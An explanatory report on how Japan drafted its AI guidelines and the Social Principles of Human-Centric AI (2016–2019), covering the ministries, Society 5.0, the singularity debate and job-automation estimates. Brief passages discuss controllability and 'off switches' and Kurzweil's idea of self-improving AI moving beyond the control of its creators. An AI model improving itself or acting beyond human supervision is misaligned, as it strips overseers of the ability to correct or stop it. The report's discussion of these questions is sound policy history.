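# Japanese government AI guidelines and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2016–2019

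## How Japan came to write AI principles: institutions, terms and dates

Between 2016 and 2019 the Japanese government and its expert advisers wrote several sets of principles for artificial intelligence (AI), among the first by any national government. The main ones are the Draft AI R&D Guidelines of July 2017 (the R&D Guidelines), for people who build AI systems, and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of March 2019 (the Social Principles), for society at large, especially lawmakers and officials. All of them are voluntary, though companies are still bound by laws on matters such as personal data and product safety.

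Public interest in AI picked up in Japan around 2015, according to Ichikawa's *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of the excitement came from deep learning, in which a program learns from a large number of examples instead of following rules written by people. Deep learning had already made computers much better at recognising pictures and speech. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one, years before most specialists had expected a machine to win. Researchers writing for Japan's parliament spoke of a third AI boom and warned readers neither to expect too much of it nor to dismiss it as a fad, according to *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence/Robotics and Work/Employment* (2018), an entry in the catalogue of EPTA, a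 network of parliamentary technology offices.

Many people in Japan remembered an earlier AI boom as having ended badly. In the 1980s the government funded the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, an attempt to build a new kind of reasoning machine. Nakamura (2019), a blogger on technology policy, called it a ten-year, 50-billion-yen failure. Nakamura thought the new state effort in AI would go better, but worried that it would fail too, since companies such as Google and Apple invested in one year the 100 billion yen that Japan expected to spend in ten. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, cites the historian Colin Garvey's view that the Fifth Generation project did well by its original aims, as open research for the public good, and that people judged it a failure because it led to no lucrative products.

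Officials also worried that Japan was falling behind. In *Development of Science and Technology* (2017), the education and science ministry (MEXT) reported that Japanese research papers had lost ground internationally in number and quality, and that public spending on research had stagnated for a decade. In its June 2019 AI strategy, the government wrote that competition between the United States and China had "left Japan in a position of having fallen behind" (quoted in Wright).

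Japan also needed labour. Its working-age population peaked in the mid-1990s and had fallen by about ten million by 2015. The introduction to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* opens with the low birthrate, the labour shortage and rural depopulation, and presents AI as a key technology for dealing with them. The people who commissioned the principles therefore had reason to want AI in wide use soon. The council behind the Social Principles listed society's acceptance of AI first in its statement of purpose, followed by its proper use.

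### The ministries and the Cabinet Office

No single ministry was responsible for AI policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees telecommunications and had a study group on intelligent machines and society by February 2015. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) oversees industry and has long led on innovation policy. The Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) funds much of the research. The Cabinet Office serves the prime minister and coordinates policy across the ministries.

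The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, chaired by the prime minister, is the Cabinet Office's council for science policy. In 2016 it had seven cabinet members, including the prime minister, and eight executive members, including Harayama, according to Harayama's description in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2016). In May 2016 the Cabinet Office set up the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society (the Advisory Board), which brought together experts in law, economics, ethics, education, business and technology.

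One of three committee members whom Wright interviewed attributed MIC's whole vocabulary to a "political struggle between three ministries". By this member's account, METI had a claim to AI as an industry and MEXT had a claim to it as a technology. MIC was responsible for networks, so it talked about an "AI network society" and about AI networking, its term for connecting AI systems to networks and to one another. Another interviewee traced the phrase "AI network society" to a Japanese way of thinking about people and machines. The bureaucratic explanation is at least simpler, and it fits METI's decision to publish separate guidance in 2018 on contracts for AI and data.

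A shortage of staff also mattered. Ichikawa argues that only MIC and METI have real expertise in AI, and even theirs is limited; the Cabinet Office borrows most of its people from those two ministries for short periods. Ichikawa blames this for how often the government rewrote its national AI strategy, first in March 2017, then in June 2019 and April 2022. The borrowing probably also helps explain why, when the Cabinet Office took up AI principles in 2018, it turned to experts whom MIC had already gathered.

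### How an advisory council works

Usually, the government puts a question to a panel of outside experts, civil servants organise the meetings and paperwork, and the government decides what to do with the panel's report.

The Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan introduced Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society built on joined physical and digital systems. A 1995 law provides for these five-year plans. The prime minister formally asked the science council for advice on the fifth plan, and the council set up an expert panel, which studied the matter for a year. MEXT records that the council replied in December 2015. The cabinet adopted the plan on 22 January 2016, according to the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0*.

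The process for the Social Principles was longer. A review council met eight times in 2018, and its minutes were detailed enough for Maruyama to run a quantitative text analysis on them in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of "Social Principles."* In February 2019 the government re-established the group under a slightly different name, with 25 members. The Cabinet Office printed the group's rules as an appendix to the principles. They made meetings public and required the chair to publish what members discussed, though the chair could close a meeting or withhold a record. The experts could only make proposals, and the ministers on the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council made the decision.

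MIC's own panel was the Conference toward AI Network Society, which began in October 2016 under Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo. An institute within the ministry runs it, according to MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2020). The Conference issued its guidelines in its own name, inside its reports, and MIC then announced them. Because no council of ministers adopted them, they carry less political weight than the Social Principles, though neither is binding.

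Companies had a large part in this. MIC's membership list, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, lists 34 members of the full Conference at about the time of the R&D Guidelines. They included professors of law, engineering and economics, the presidents or chairmen of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, the head of Microsoft's Japanese arm, and a public policy director from Google. METI, MEXT and the Cabinet Office sent observers. Firms that would later have to decide whether to follow the guidelines thus sat with the experts who drafted them, and such a group was unlikely to ask for fines.

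Ten of the 25 members of the 2019 council are also listed as members of MIC's earlier Conference or one of its two subcommittees. Sudoh chaired both the Conference and the council. The ten included Susumu Hirano, a professor of policy studies who led MIC's subcommittee on principles for developers; the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo; and Arisa Ema, who studies the place of science in society. Wright takes the overlap as a sign that few people in Japan worked on these questions.

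Members also came from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' professional body. The society had set up an ethics committee after a public outcry over a journal cover showing a humanoid maid with a broom, and after lobbying by Ema. The Conference drew on that committee for its agenda and several of its experts, who brought the habit of treating ethics as ELSI, the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications.

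The overlap provided continuity, since people who had argued over the wording of one document already knew where the disagreements lay when they started on the next. It also kept the range of participants narrow. By Ema's count, women made up 13.8 percent of the people who wrote the Social Principles, and Wright puts their share of the Conference at about 5 percent. The overlap continued in 2023, when the government formed an AI Strategy Council with Matsuo as chair and Ema as a member, according to the Cabinet Office's list of members (*AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*).

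### Soft law, ELSI, AGI and controllability

Soft law means guidelines that are not legally binding but are still expected to shape conduct. For example, announcements on Japanese trains ask passengers not to talk on the phone. Nobody fines a passenger who does, yet most carriages stay quiet because other passengers expect it. The Conference described the R&D Guidelines as "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". Ichikawa thinks the approach can work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their dealings with government. But Ichikawa also concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that people with bad intentions will ignore them.

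ELSI refers to the study of a technology's ethical, legal and social implications alongside its development. Before a home DNA test goes on sale, for example, someone should ask whether an insurer may see the result, and whether a customer who finds a dangerous gene should tell a brother or sister. The practice goes back to the Human Genome Project in the United States, which started an ELSI programme in 1990, and the term first entered a Japanese government policy document in 2004. Koichi Mikami and colleagues, including Ema, argue that ELSI work in Japan tends to come after the research and apart from it, so that ethicists end up easing the introduction of a technology whose direction engineers have already settled. Wright takes up this criticism, and the 2016 science plan gives it some support by calling for ethical guidelines "as and when necessary in response to advances in leading-edge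 research".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go but could do nothing else. An AGI would have the range of a good office assistant, who can rebook a train, calm an angry caller, spot a mistake in an invoice and learn a new job the following week. In the Japanese debate, AGI was closely linked to the singularity, a predicted point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Ichikawa separates fears about AGI, including the fear that it could threaten human survival, from the ordinary social risks of any new technology, such as accidents or violations of rights. The Advisory Board concentrated on the ordinary risks, and Harayama told a British-Japanese meeting in November 2016 that it was looking at technologies people could expect in the near future, "not science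 fiction!" But its final report, the Cabinet Office's *「人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会」報告書* (2017), did include a two-page note headed "Will AI surpass humans?"

Controllability is the principle that people should be able to supervise an AI system and to correct or stop it, as a driver using cruise control can still press the brake. It differs from transparency, which concerns whether anyone can check or explain what a system did. A driver can stop a car without knowing how the cruise control works. Harayama listed the "question of 'off switches'" among the policy challenges of 2016. The Conference made controllability one of its nine principles for developers. According to the summary by the MIC official Tsuchiya in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), developers should "pay attention to" controllability, which is a weaker duty than having to build in a way to stop the system.

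### The documents in order

At a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, MIC distributed eight tentative principles for AI research and development. Tsuchiya reports that the other countries agreed to lead international discussion of such guidelines. The Conference issued its nine principles in July 2017, according to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). Two years later, the Conference presented its AI Utilization Guidelines (the Utilization Guidelines), with ten principles for service providers and users, in its *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019).

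The Social Principles formally rank above the two sets of MIC guidelines, though the guidelines for developers came out 20 months before them. The Principles are for society as a whole, and they call on developers and business operators to draw up principles of their own. The MIC guidelines serve as practical help for anyone who does so. The Conference's *Report 2020* (2020) describes the relationship this way.

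| Date | Document | Issuing body | Addressee | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2016 | Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan | Cabinet, on the science council's advice | Government, universities, industry and citizens | Cabinet decision under the 1995 law; a policy plan |
| April 2016 | Eight tentative principles for AI research and development | MIC | G7 governments | Proposal for discussion; not binding |
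| 24 March 2017 | Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society | Advisory Board | Policymakers, researchers and the public | Advisory report; not binding |
| 28 July 2017 | R&D Guidelines | The Conference | Developers of AI systems | Draft soft law, for international discussion |
| 2018 | Draft AI Utilization Principles | The Conference | Service providers and users | Draft soft law |
| 29 March 2019 | Social Principles | Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council | Society, especially legislators and officials; also developers and operators | Government decision; not binding |
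| June 2019 | AI Strategy 2019 | Government of Japan | Ministries, with a call on companies to follow the Social Principles | Government strategy; not a law |
| 9 August 2019 | Utilization Guidelines | The Conference | Mainly AI service providers and business users | Soft law |

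## Society 5.0: the national plan behind the principles

The Social Principles take Society 5.0 as their goal, so its assumptions shaped the purpose they give AI. The Government of Japan's *The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (2016), which covered 2016 to 2020, introduced Society 5.0.

The plan responds to concerns about an ageing population, a weakening research record and a loss of public confidence in scientists after the 2011 earthquake, the nuclear accident that followed and a case of research fraud. It proposes a "super smart society", in which networks would link objects, services and people, and these links would lead to new businesses. AI had a modest role at first. The plan lists it as one of seven technologies for handling information in cyberspace, alongside cybersecurity and faster networks.

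### Five stages, and a comparison with Germany

The "5.0" marks a fifth kind of society. According to a footnote in the plan, it will follow the hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies, with science and technology leading the way. In slides from November 2016, Harayama drew a lesson from each earlier stage. Hunter-gatherers stood for sustainability because they lived in symbiosis with nature, and farming stood for inclusiveness because it brought the beginnings of human organisation. Industry stood for efficiency, and the information society for the power of intellect.

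The numbering of societies is crude history, but it gave officials a way to talk about Japan's decline. In a September 2020 paper, Cabinet Office staff described Japan as the most successful country of Society 3.0, the industrial age. In Society 4.0, they wrote, Japanese companies used computers to run their old procedures while American platform companies invented new kinds of business. By their account, more computerisation of the same sort would bring Japan only to "Society 4.5".

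Germany already had a programme called Industry 4.0, which applied digital networks to manufacturing. The Japanese drafters mentioned it alongside similar American and Chinese programmes, and said that Japan should go further, into transport, health care, finance and public services, because of its falling birthrate. The Japanese plan was broader in scope but used much the same techniques, and manufacturing stayed near its centre. The government chose eleven systems to develop first, and its three "core systems" were transport, energy and manufacturing. Community care for older people came in the next group. The drafters also hoped to export the results, turning problems such as ageing into a commercial strength.

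### From sensors to services

An air conditioner works the same way on a small scale. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a small computer compares it with the setting, and the machine starts or stops cooling. The government wanted feedback loops like this for whole towns and industries.

Cabinet Office slides describe how Society 5.0 would work. Sensors in physical space collect information about people, machines and their surroundings. The data accumulates in cyberspace, where AI analyses it. The results then return to physical space as information, as proposals or as instructions to machines. MEXT (2023) adds a middle step, in which computers simulate parts of society and predict what will happen to them. In the information society, people had to search through too much information and make sense of it themselves, work that AI would do for them in Society 5.0.

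Single loops of this kind already existed in 2016. The more ambitious goal was to connect them so that many systems could share data such as maps, weather and satellite positions. That would require common data formats and interfaces, and shared security technology. The drafters conceded that nobody could build such a framework right away, and planned to improve the eleven systems one by one and connect them in stages.

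In June 2017 the Cabinet Office illustrated Society 5.0 with scenes from family life. In one, the local railway and bus lines have closed, and an older person drives to the shops, to the hospital and to meet friends for Go, which worries the family. Then a self-driving bus starts running on the prefectural road, and the person can make these trips without the car. In another, an elderly father who lives far from town consults his doctor remotely and has to visit the clinic only once a month instead of once a week. AI helps to produce a care plan for his wife, who needs nursing care. Her condition improves, and she spends more time at home.

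The wife's case shows how the steps fit together. The Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Fields of Healthcare and Caregiving* lists the kinds of data AI would use: live readings from the body, records from places of care, information on treatments and infections, and data about the environment. AI looks for patterns in the data and proposes a plan, which people then carry out, perhaps with robots taking on some of the physical strain.

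The bus goes through the same steps with different data, such as the vehicle's own sensor readings and live traffic reports, which the Cabinet Office's *Examples of Creating New Value in the Field of Mobility* mentions. Its output goes straight to the steering and brakes, so nobody can review a braking decision before the bus acts on it, whereas a care manager can read a proposed plan and reject it. This difference largely determines what kind of human control is possible, but the official scenes don't address it. They do include one safeguard, which is that doctors may combine a patient's scattered records only with the patient's consent.

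Some towns tried versions of these ideas. The Cabinet Office's review of the Fifth Plan, with data from 2019, listed an AI care-planning project in the city of Toyohashi that aimed to improve people's physical condition and hold down spending on care benefits. A patient's recovery serves both aims, but they can conflict when a patient will never get better. In those cases, it matters a good deal which aim the software is designed to prioritize.

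### From "super smart" to "human-centred"

The government's definition of Society 5.0 changed within a few years. The Fifth Plan defines it as a society that can supply everyone with what they need, when they need it and in the right quantity, whatever their age, gender, region or language. The Cabinet Office now defines it as "a human-centered society" that combines economic development with the solution of social problems by integrating cyberspace and physical space. The Cabinet Office website and MEXT both credit this wording to the Fifth Plan, but the defining passage in the plan's English translation is the earlier one, which describes a super smart society.

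Harayama was already using the slogan "Technology-driven ➡ Human-centered" in November 2016. Two months later, Harayama's slides for another talk on behalf of the Cabinet Office's science council still gave the older definition but added that people were at the core. The new wording seems to have replaced the older one gradually.

"Human-centred" can mean that a system should benefit people or that people should control it. When Cabinet Office staff explained the phrase in 2020, they meant that it should benefit people. They wrote that earlier societies had pursued wealth, measured it by GDP and expected it to bring happiness. Society 5.0 would pursue well-being directly, mainly by preventing problems. AI-based systems would tell people what to do before an illness or a disaster struck, and people would stay healthy without having to think about it. People in such a society could live very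 comfortably while making few decisions themselves.

The Sixth Plan, which the cabinet adopted in March 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic, kept the human-centred language and the idea of joining cyberspace with physical space. It added resilience against threats, public safety and "diverse well-being". It also gave more weight to control. As the Cabinet Office describes the plan, every element of society is to have a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the real thing, and citizens are to play a central role in decisions. It is unclear how citizens would take part in decisions about a digital twin. The government scheduled a Seventh Plan, covering fiscal 2026 to 2030, for cabinet approval by March 2026. Mizui's *The 7th Science, Technology, and Innovation Basic Plan of Japan* lists stronger basic research as the first of that plan's six pillars.

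### The case for the vision

Supporters could argue that a country with fewer workers and more old people must either accept fewer services or find machines to provide some of them. Harayama added a moral argument that innovation should serve society as well as growth and leave nobody out ("Everybody on board").

Business groups were even more enthusiastic. *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0*, from Keidanren, the country's main business federation, promises freedom from anxiety and from the constraints of age, gender and place. Its goals include no damage from crime, disasters or cyberattacks, and no difference in quality of life between cities and regions.

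The electronics industry association JEITA took a similar line in *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018), calling AI a "golden opportunity to make people and society happy". But JEITA was also unusually specific about the risks, and gave more practical guidance on them than the national plan had. It warned that a product that keeps learning after release may behave in ways that users neither expect nor want. It said that providers remain responsible after the sale and should supply systems to record and monitor "unnatural behavior". It also listed unresolved legal questions, such as how providers and users should share liability, and whether the rules for contracts between people should apply to contracts with an AI. Manufacturers have their own reasons to want clear rules, since customers may hesitate to buy a machine if nobody knows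 who pays for an accident.

Harayama had doubts about the government's role and asked, on the last slide of the January 2017 talk, whether government-led innovation had reached its limits and who the main actors should be.

### The case against it

The most common complaint about Society 5.0 is that it puts technology first and makes people fit in with it. Wright makes this argument in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, citing the later call in the Social Principles for an "AI-Ready Society". The plan's footnote on the stages of history also supports this reading. The 2020 paper by Cabinet Office staff, however, calls digital technology necessary but not sufficient for Society 5.0, and says that people's passion for overcoming their problems moves society from one stage to the next. Yet the paper also expects laws, schools, companies and possibly even the family to change along the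 way, and it does not explain how the public could reject any of these changes.

Wright also points out that Japan had heard similar promises before. From the end of the 1960s, government and industry said computers would bring shorter working hours, more creativity and a harmonious, classless society. Morris-Suzuki examined these claims in a 1988 book, *Beyond Computopia*, and predicted insecure jobs, lost skills and more surveillance instead. Wright thinks these predictions have come true. The comparison is a good reason for suspicion, though past disappointments with computers don't show what AI will do.

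A second objection is that nobody can test whether Japan has achieved Society 5.0. The Fifth Plan calls for numerical targets only where officials can express a goal in numbers, and warns them against chasing targets for their own sake. That is sensible advice for research policy, but it leaves no way to tell when the main goal has been met. Keidanren's goals do have numbers, but all of them are zero, which no country will ever reach. The Cabinet Office's review uses the idea loosely, and its examples of local progress include chatbots that answer residents' questions and software that copies data from one form to another. The reviewers even found that some local governments with no policy on Society 5.0 seemed to be moving towards it anyway, which makes it hard to see what would count as failure.

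Critics also say that the vision hides conflicts between people. The plan's definition includes overcoming differences of age, gender, region and language, but not of income. A critic interviewed by the business publisher Raconteur compared robot care to conveyor-belt sushi, since people with money would still choose the master chef, or the human carer, and everyone else would get the machine. Wright argues that talk of a future without barriers draws attention away from present discrimination, including discrimination against women in the AI field itself. Officials later took up some of these concerns. The 2020 paper covers poverty among the young and the spread of insecure work, but it treats them as anxieties for technology and better policy to relieve, and barely discusses who would gain or lose from automation.

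### What the public knew and what the government delivered

Few people had heard of Society 5.0 while the government was writing its AI principles. In 2019 only 12.9 percent of respondents recognised the term, according to the Cabinet Office. By October 2021, 23.6 percent of the same age groups recognised it, including people who had heard the term but did not know what it meant. Among women in their sixties the figure was 9.6 percent. Over the same two years, recognition of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals rose from 26.4 to 87.2 percent, so policy jargon could reach the public if schools, companies and television took it up. A 2026 survey report for the Cabinet Office still dealt with how to make people feel that Society 5.0 was relevant to them.

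Institutions had not taken up the term widely either. The Cabinet Office searched the annual securities reports of 3,665 listed companies from 2016 to July 2019 and found that 48 mentioned Society 5.0, a super smart society or a human-centred society. In 2018 alone, nearly a quarter of the companies mentioned AI. Four of the 86 national universities used one of the official names in their plans for 2019, as did 22 of the 47 prefectures in their long-term plans. These counts measure how widely the names were used, and a company could easily work towards Society 5.0 without naming it.

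The Japan Economic Foundation reports that the cabinet built its 2017 growth strategy around Society 5.0 and chose five fields for it, including healthy ageing, transport and financial technology. In the farming town of Miyaki, in Saga prefecture, drones photographed the fields and AI found the pests in the pictures. Farmers no longer had to walk round their paddies to check, and they used less pesticide without losing yield, according to the Cabinet Office's review. Nationally, however, the government admitted in its 2021 summary of the Sixth Plan that digitalisation had mostly made existing work more efficient, which counts as Society 4.5 by the 2020 paper's standard.

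### Which risks the vision brought into view

Officials thought of society as a set of connected systems, so they soon saw the danger of cyberattacks. The Fifth Plan warns that attacks will do more physical damage as cyberspace and the real world merge, and it calls on engineers to build in security from the design stage. It also calls for research on the protection of personal data and the responsibility of manufacturers. The 2020 paper also warns about bad data, because a wrong input to a medical system can kill a patient.

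The same paper shows how the vision could make safeguards look like obstacles. It criticizes excessive rules, including "ethical standards", for making personal data practically unusable in many cases. It also describes Japan's large and "relatively homogeneous" population as an advantage in collecting good data. A few lines earlier, it warns that bias in data is hard to correct, but it does not address how well a system trained on data from such a population would serve people who differ from that population.

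The plan's chapter on Society 5.0 has much less on how machines might go wrong without an attacker. The drafters expected connected systems to widen "the range of autonomy and automation" and saw this as a benefit. They promised to develop a risk-management function for the shared platform, but did not discuss what would happen if a fault in one system spread to the others, or how people would stop a misbehaving system, the problem behind Harayama's question about off switches ten months later.

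The chapter also doesn't discuss workers who lose their jobs to machines, probably because the drafters were thinking of jobs that would go unfilled. The Cabinet Office did ask the public in a 2019 survey to weigh the hope of cheaper and better products against the fear of unemployment, poverty and wider inequality, and hope outweighed fear. Fear outweighed hope on health care, where the survey mentioned possible wrong diagnoses and malfunctioning surgical robots, and the two were about equal on self-driving vehicles.

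## The public debate over the singularity and lost jobs

While the government was planning Society 5.0, newspapers and broadcasters were asking whether machines would overtake people and how many jobs would remain. Isamu Yamamoto, an economist at Keio University, searched the morning edition of the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business daily, for the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. It appeared in 107 articles in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. In the introduction to a 2019 book on the economics of AI, Yamamoto wrote that academic work on the subject had grown much more slowly. The public debate therefore relied heavily on a few forecasts.

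### How 2045 became a familiar date

The 2045 date for the singularity came from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* projected the growth of computing power. A chart in MIC's *インテリジェント化が加速するICTの未来像に関する研究会 報告書2015* (2015) illustrates the projection, with one personal computer matching the capacity of one person in 2029 and passing that of the whole human race in 2045. Kurzweil's singularity also requires AI that can improve itself. Once a system can make itself even slightly better, the improved version can do the same, and progress moves beyond the control of the people who started it.

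By mid-2015 Japanese writers were calling the predicted singularity the "2045 problem". Hiroguchi, in slides for the Japan Network Security Association, listed some of the events that had spread it. The public broadcaster NHK showed a special called *Next World* in January 2015, and the journal of Japan's information-processing society ran a special issue on whether the singularity was 30 years away. That September the magazine *WIRED* held a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo with METI as co-host. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) reports that over 600 people came and the organisers had to add a second room. It also asks how many readers would have reacted to the number 2045 only two years earlier.

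The 2045 date soon appeared in explanations of government policy. In April 2016, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that some experts expected AI to surpass the human brain by that year, and gave this as background to Japan's proposal for international rules. A few months later, the council revising the national school curriculum mentioned both the date and the forecast that machines could take over nearly half of all jobs.

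Some Japanese researchers thought the prediction was roughly right. In March 2015 Yamakawa, Ichise and Inoue published an engineering journal article titled, in translation, "Artificial general intelligence will set off the technological singularity". A non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, was trying to build AGI by combining learning programs the way the brain seems to combine its parts. It expected to have the necessary research in sight by 2030.

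### Matsuo, Kawakami and Arai

Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who published a popular book in 2015 called *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?*, took a position between the believers and the sceptics. Matsuo explained it in February 2015 at the first meeting of an MIC study group, according to MIC's minutes. Matsuo called deep learning the field's biggest breakthrough in 50 years because programs could now work out for themselves which features of the data mattered. An older medical program might learn that two diseases tend to occur together, while a newer one might notice that a group of symptoms pointed to a blood-sugar disorder that caused several diseases. Matsuo thought it was time to return to the field's early hypothesis that machine intelligence could develop far beyond human intelligence.

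Matsuo did not accept the idea of runaway self-improvement. Matsuo argued that a computer might do nearly everything a mind does and still be a long way from redesigning its own program, and found it hard to imagine one building something better than itself. Matsuo also separated the question of how intelligent a machine could become from whether it would have the instincts and desires of a living thing. Matsuo considered human misuse the more pressing danger, since an army could use such machines or a single company could keep them to itself. Programs that write software have since made the gap between intelligence and self-improvement look narrower than it did in 2015. The distinction between intelligence and desire still holds up well, though a machine may not need desires like ours to cause trouble while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

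At the same meeting Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the internet company Dwango, said that the singularity would not come and did not need to. Kawakami's reason was that computers had already passed human intelligence, and people still did better only in subjects that nobody had turned into data. Kawakami was more worried that Japan's best programmers were leaving for foreign firms.

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, argued in a bestselling 2018 book that the singularity would not come. Arai drew on the Todai Robot, a project started in 2011 to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. By 2016 the program was scoring better than about four in five of the students who took the same mock examination. That was enough for many universities but not for Tokyo, and the team gave up on the original goal. Arai argued that the robot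 had picked right answers without understanding the questions, because computers can only calculate, and mathematics can express logic, probability and statistics but not meaning.

Arai was still worried about jobs. If a program that understood nothing could beat most students, then those students might not understand much either, and Arai's own reading tests suggested that many of them struggled with their textbooks. They would have little to offer an employer that a machine could not. This argument has held up better than Arai's claim that AI had a permanent limit, which was inferred from what one program could not do in 2016. Later language models have gone far past the Todai Robot by using statistics on a much larger scale. People still disagree about whether these models understand anything, but that makes little difference to an office worker whose tasks they can do.

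### Inoue's economy without workers

Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University, made the boldest economic argument. In October 2015 Inoue wrote in the business magazine *Weekly Economist* that in 30 years only a tenth of the population would be able to work. Inoue's conference paper *The Second Great Divergence* (2016) explains what would happen to growth in such a world, assuming that AGI arrives around 2030 and can replace human labour.

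Inoue starts from the usual economic model, in which firms need both machines and workers. Because the number of workers is limited, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and buying more machines cannot sustain growth forever. In the long run the economy grows only as fast as its technology improves, which Inoue thinks is why rich countries such as Japan grow by only 1 or 2 percent a year.

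If machines can do all the work, output depends on capital alone and the formula becomes Y = AK, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines (including AI) and A is the level of technology. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, because a shortage of workers no longer limits output. If people invest a share *s* of output, a share *δ* of the machines wears out each year and technology improves at the rate *g*, output grows at the rate *s*A − *δ* + *g*. A keeps rising, so the growth rate rises too.

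As an invented example, suppose A is 0.4, 20 percent of output goes into investment, and each year 5 percent of machines wear out and technology improves by 2 percent. The economy grows by 8 − 5 + 2 = 5 percent a year. After about 35 years A has doubled, and growth is 16 − 5 + 2 = 13 percent.

Countries that adopted AGI early would therefore leave the others behind, as Europe and North America left Asia behind after the first industrial revolution, hence the "second divergence" of the title. In a longer version of the paper the following year, Inoue concluded that the share of people in work and the share of income going to wages would both approach zero, while the owners of capital would receive almost everything. Inoue proposed a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, to support people who owned no capital.

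The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that machines can fully replace workers. If even a few essential jobs still need people, growth slows again. Inoue's history of farming suggests another problem. In that account, living standards hardly rose for thousands of years, partly because nobody could make more land, yet the AK model leaves out land, fuel and minerals.

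Anyone who accepted the argument had a strong reason to want Japan to build AGI first, and to think about sharing the proceeds afterwards, so it was not a plea for caution.

### The 49 percent estimate

In December 2015 the consulting firm Nomura Research Institute published the debate's most famous figure. Its *日本の労働人口の49％が人工知能やロボット等で代替可能に* reported that about 49 percent of Japan's workers were in occupations that computers could technically take over in 10 to 20 years. Nomura produced the estimate with Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, whose 2013 study had put the figure for the United States at 47 percent.

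The method had four steps.

1. The researchers took survey data on 601 occupations from a Japanese labour research institute, which had asked at least 30 people in each about their skills, knowledge and working conditions.
2. They chose 51 occupations as examples and labelled each one as automatable or not. Most of the labels came from a workshop of experts at Oxford. Of the 51, they marked 24 as automatable.
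3. A computer model learned which features went with which label. It then gave every occupation a probability, on the principle that occupations with similar features should have similar chances of automation.
4. Nomura added up the workers in all occupations that scored 66 percent or more, and divided by the total number of people in work.

For the third step, Nomura's consultant Ueda reported an accuracy score of 98.9 percent in slides for the labour ministry. That score measures how well the model reproduces the experts' labels, not whether the experts were right. Their judgements could also change. Chiba and Fukuda (2023) point out in *職業の自動化確率についての日米比較* that restaurant floor staff counted as impossible to automate in the American study and as automatable in the Japanese one. They also complain that Nomura named only three of the ten features in its final model, which makes the result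 difficult to check.

News reports often got the number wrong. An Associated Press story carried by the South China Morning Post said that the researchers had counted jobs in which machines could do more than 66 percent of the tasks. The 66 percent was actually the probability that a computer could do *all* of one person's work. Nomura left out wages, the supply of workers and everything else that decides whether a firm buys a machine. A Nomura researcher, Yumi Wakao, told Vice that the figure was "only a hypothetical technical calculation", and Ueda later described it as a maximum.

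Other economists soon reached very different figures. Arntz and colleagues (2016) objected that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. They used an international survey of adult skills, which asks people what they do at work, to estimate how much each task, along with factors such as age and education, raised or lowered Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then recalculated the risk and found that only 9 percent of American workers were at high risk, compared with 47 percent in the original study.

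| Estimate | Country | What the researchers scored | Workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | United States | Occupations | 47% |
| Nomura, 2015 | Japan | Occupations | 49% |
| David (2015), in *Computer technology and probable job destructions in Japan* | Japan | Occupations | about 55% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | United States | Workers' tasks | 9% |
| Chiba and Fukuda, 2023 | Japan | Occupations, with 2020 data | 41.1% |

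The low figure depends in part on the same estimates as the high ones, because Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. If the Oxford experts misjudged what computers would be able to do, the error affects both methods.

Researchers also disagreed about whether women were more at risk than men. David found no significant difference in Japan. Hamaguchi and Kondo (2018), in *Regional Employment and Artificial Intelligence in Japan*, studied how occupations vary by region and found that women faced higher risks.

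### A supermarket clerk under both methods

Supermarket clerks are on Nomura's list of 100 occupations that computers could probably take over. Nomura used a model to compare the average clerk's survey answers with those of workers whose jobs experts had marked as automatable. The answers were similar enough to put the probability of automation above 66 percent, so Nomura counted every supermarket clerk in Japan among the 49 percent of workers whose jobs could be automated.

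A task-based study would start with the tasks that fill a clerk's day, which include working the till, looking for empty shelves, checking deliveries, and helping undecided customers choose what to buy. Till work raises the clerk's risk score, while advice and persuasion lower it. A clerk who does plenty of both may score below the high-risk threshold and be counted as safe, even if a machine takes over the till.

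The first method therefore counts a clerk as wholly replaceable, while the second may not count the same clerk at all. Kishi, who worked on the Nomura study, was more hopeful in an interview with Recruit Shingaku Soken (2018), an education research institute. Kishi said machines would take over the till and clerks would have more time to advise customers.

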